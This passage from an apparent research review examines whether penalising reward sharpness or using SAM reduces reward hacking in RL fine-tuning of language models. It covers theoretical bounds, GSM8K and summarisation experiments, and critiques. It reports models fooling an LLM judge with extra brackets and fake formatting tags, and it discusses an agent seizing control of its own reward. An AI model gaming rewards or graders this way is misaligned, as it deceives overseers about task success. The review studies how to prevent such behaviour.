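where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they calculate the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, and calculate it again.

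They call a maximum $\theta^*$ flat if changing the weights by any amount up to $\mathcal E$ lowers the average proxy reward by at most $\hat L$. Lee and Yoon had assumed that the reward does not drop. A policy is robust if it rarely produces a sharp pair, meaning two actions within a distance $\delta$ of each other whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$.

For a Gaussian policy with fixed noise $Z$, they prove that the slope of the proxy reward at the mean action of a flat maximum is at most

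$$G=\frac{\hat L}{D}+\frac{\beta D}{2}+\beta\,\mathbb E\lVert Z\rVert.$$

Here $D$ is the distance over which flatness in the weights carries over to the mean action, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the proxy reward can change. If $K/\delta$ is above $G$, a sharp pair can occur only when the noise moves at least one of the two actions further than $(K/\delta-G)/\beta$ from the mean.

The bound is weak for a very narrow peak. On the narrow hill $\beta$ is 200, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the last term is already 16, while the steepest slope anywhere on the hill is about 12, and flatness therefore rules out nothing. The bound is also useless when $D$ is close to zero, as it would be for a network whose weights barely affect its actions.

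A second result connects sharp pairs to errors in the proxy. If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions, a proxy that changes faster must be wrong about some pairs. Let $P$ be the probability of a sharp pair. The proxy's loss in predicting human choices then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=10\%$, this is 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. So sharp pairs imply an inaccurate proxy, but a lack of them does not imply an accurate one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a flat maximum can also be wrong, and that their method might then encourage reward hacking.

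The theory assumes continuous actions with a meaningful distance between them, which texts lack, so the case for language models depends on the experiments. In the first, models summarised Reddit posts, and a stronger reward model served as the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues used the periodic resets of the KL reference described in the previous section. Between resets, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's error fell together once the reward had levelled off. Resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. They helped in three of the four models tested, and weakening the KL penalty alone worked less well.

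The next tests used the explicit penalty. On a set of general instructions, it gave a 3-billion-parameter model a win rate of 59%, compared with 53% with a KL penalty and 44% with neither. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K word problems when either a fixed rule or another language model judged the answers during training.

| Training method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
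|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient grew as this began, which supports the idea that these particular exploits were sharp. The accuracy figures are good evidence that the penalty is useful, but weaker evidence about why it works. The penalty also discourages any fast change in the reward, so it could help by slowing the model's approach to an exploit of any shape.

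*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models (2026)* makes a similar argument for image generators. It describes reward models as inherently sharp and reports less reward hacking after smoothing the reward over small changes to the image and the weights.

### Flatness and the spread of answers

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applies SAM to a different problem, the distribution sharpening seen in RLVR. It uses a SAM update only every few steps and an ordinary update otherwise. The table compares the results with those of ordinary GRPO. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks.

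| Model and subject | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, with SAM | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.6% | 15.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 6.5% | 6.5% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 18.5% | 18.2% | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, programming | 56.7% | 54.5% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

On average across the benchmarks, the first model lost the ability to solve 6.3% of all problems during GRPO training, and 2.8% when SAM was used. Tests of the model's sensitivity to random weight changes confirmed that SAM had led to a flatter region.

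SAM also improved average pass@256 with two variants of GRPO, so the pattern is consistent. But each result comes from three runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average mathematics scores overlap in every comparison. Kim and colleagues also report two different intervals for the same GRPO runs, ±3.7 and ±1.7 points. The programming result is clearer because its intervals do not overlap.

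They analyse two correct answers, one more likely than the other, and show that SAM slows the growth of the gap between them. However, they assume that the part of the update that narrows the gap outweighs the remaining terms, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. They also measured the gap during training and found that it was smaller with SAM, which is better evidence.

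More varied answers are useful when a program can pick out the right one, but they don't show that the model avoided a narrow optimum.

### Exploits that tolerate mistakes

The Nietzsche bonus shows how a steep rise in reward can be mistaken for a narrow optimum. The reward rises steeply because a small change in behaviour is enough to earn the bonus. But once the word is in the text, the model can change nearly any other word and keep the bonus, so the optimum is broad. A preference for longer answers, a known flaw in some reward models, can be exploited with even less precision.

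Elliott and colleagues expect nearly the opposite of what the sharpness theory predicts. They suggest that reward models learn simple patterns such as "longer is better", and that a bias towards simple policies then makes the problem worse. If they are right, an exploit might be the simpler solution that training favours.

Some exploits require precision. A reply in the comments on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes an agent that needs five specific actions to take control of its own reward. Four right actions and one wrong one would earn it little. Another reader compares this with cheating in an exam, where a tired student who works honestly gets a lower mark, but one who cheats may get caught and score nothing.

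Whether a strategy requires precision also depends on the agent's abilities. The same reader imagines a pilot who earns 100 for landing on an aircraft carrier, loses 1,000 for crashing, and gets 0 for ejecting safely. Landing is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 91% of the time. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react can't correct a late mistake and should eject. One who reacts in a tenth of a second can recover from most errors, so landing becomes tolerant of mistakes.

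The reply is right that intelligence doesn't change where the reward is wrong, but intelligence can affect how sharp an exploit is. In a task with many steps, the return after a mistake depends on what the policy does next, so an agent that can recover has a flatter optimum under the same reward. More capable agents may therefore find exploits that a preference for flatness doesn't discourage.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* objects more broadly that the agent receives only the reward, which doesn't distinguish hacks from honest strategies. The commenter sees no obvious reason why a distinction that exists only in the designer's mind should correspond to a difference in geometry, and suggests measuring how the reward varies around known exploits and around other solutions. This would test for such a difference more directly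 than observing lower rates of hacking does.

### When the intended solution is narrow

A preference for flatness could keep an agent from reaching a narrow solution that the designer wants, as in the two-hill example. Suppose the agent has no action noise, and the designer penalises the squared gradient with weight $\gamma$. At the foot of a hill, the slope gets steeper as the agent climbs, so the penalty grows along with the reward. By a hand calculation, any $\gamma$ between about 0.006 and 1.1 creates a barrier around the narrow hill but leaves the wide one easy to climb. At $\gamma=0.1$, an agent approaching the narrow hill stops about 0.35 from its centre, where it gets almost no reward.

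The penalty does not push away an agent that is already near the top of the narrow hill. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp, so the penalty is zero there. This suggests that a designer might reach a narrow solution by removing the penalty before the agent gets to the barrier. The gradient is also small on the plateaus where softmax agents stall, so a low penalty doesn't show that the agent has found a good flat optimum.

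Some experiments partly measured the drawbacks of favouring flat optima. In the programming test, SAM lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.2 points, which matters if the user will see only one answer. Kim and colleagues also found that applying SAM every five steps instead of every ten improved results over many attempts but noticeably reduced accuracy on the first. In the GSM8K experiments, the gradient penalty made the model slightly worse at following the required format, which must be matched exactly.

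However, the penalty improved accuracy on GSM8K even though each problem has one correct number. Many different explanations lead to that number, so the intended solution may be broad in the space of texts. Ackermann and colleagues concede that their assumption of a smooth true reward would fail if only one answer in one specific format were right. Neither their experiments nor those of Kim and colleagues include a task with a known narrow solution, so they do not directly measure how much a preference for flatness reduces performance on such tasks. A test could use a task like the hovering drone, where designers can calculate the best controller in advance and check whether this preference keeps training from reaching it.
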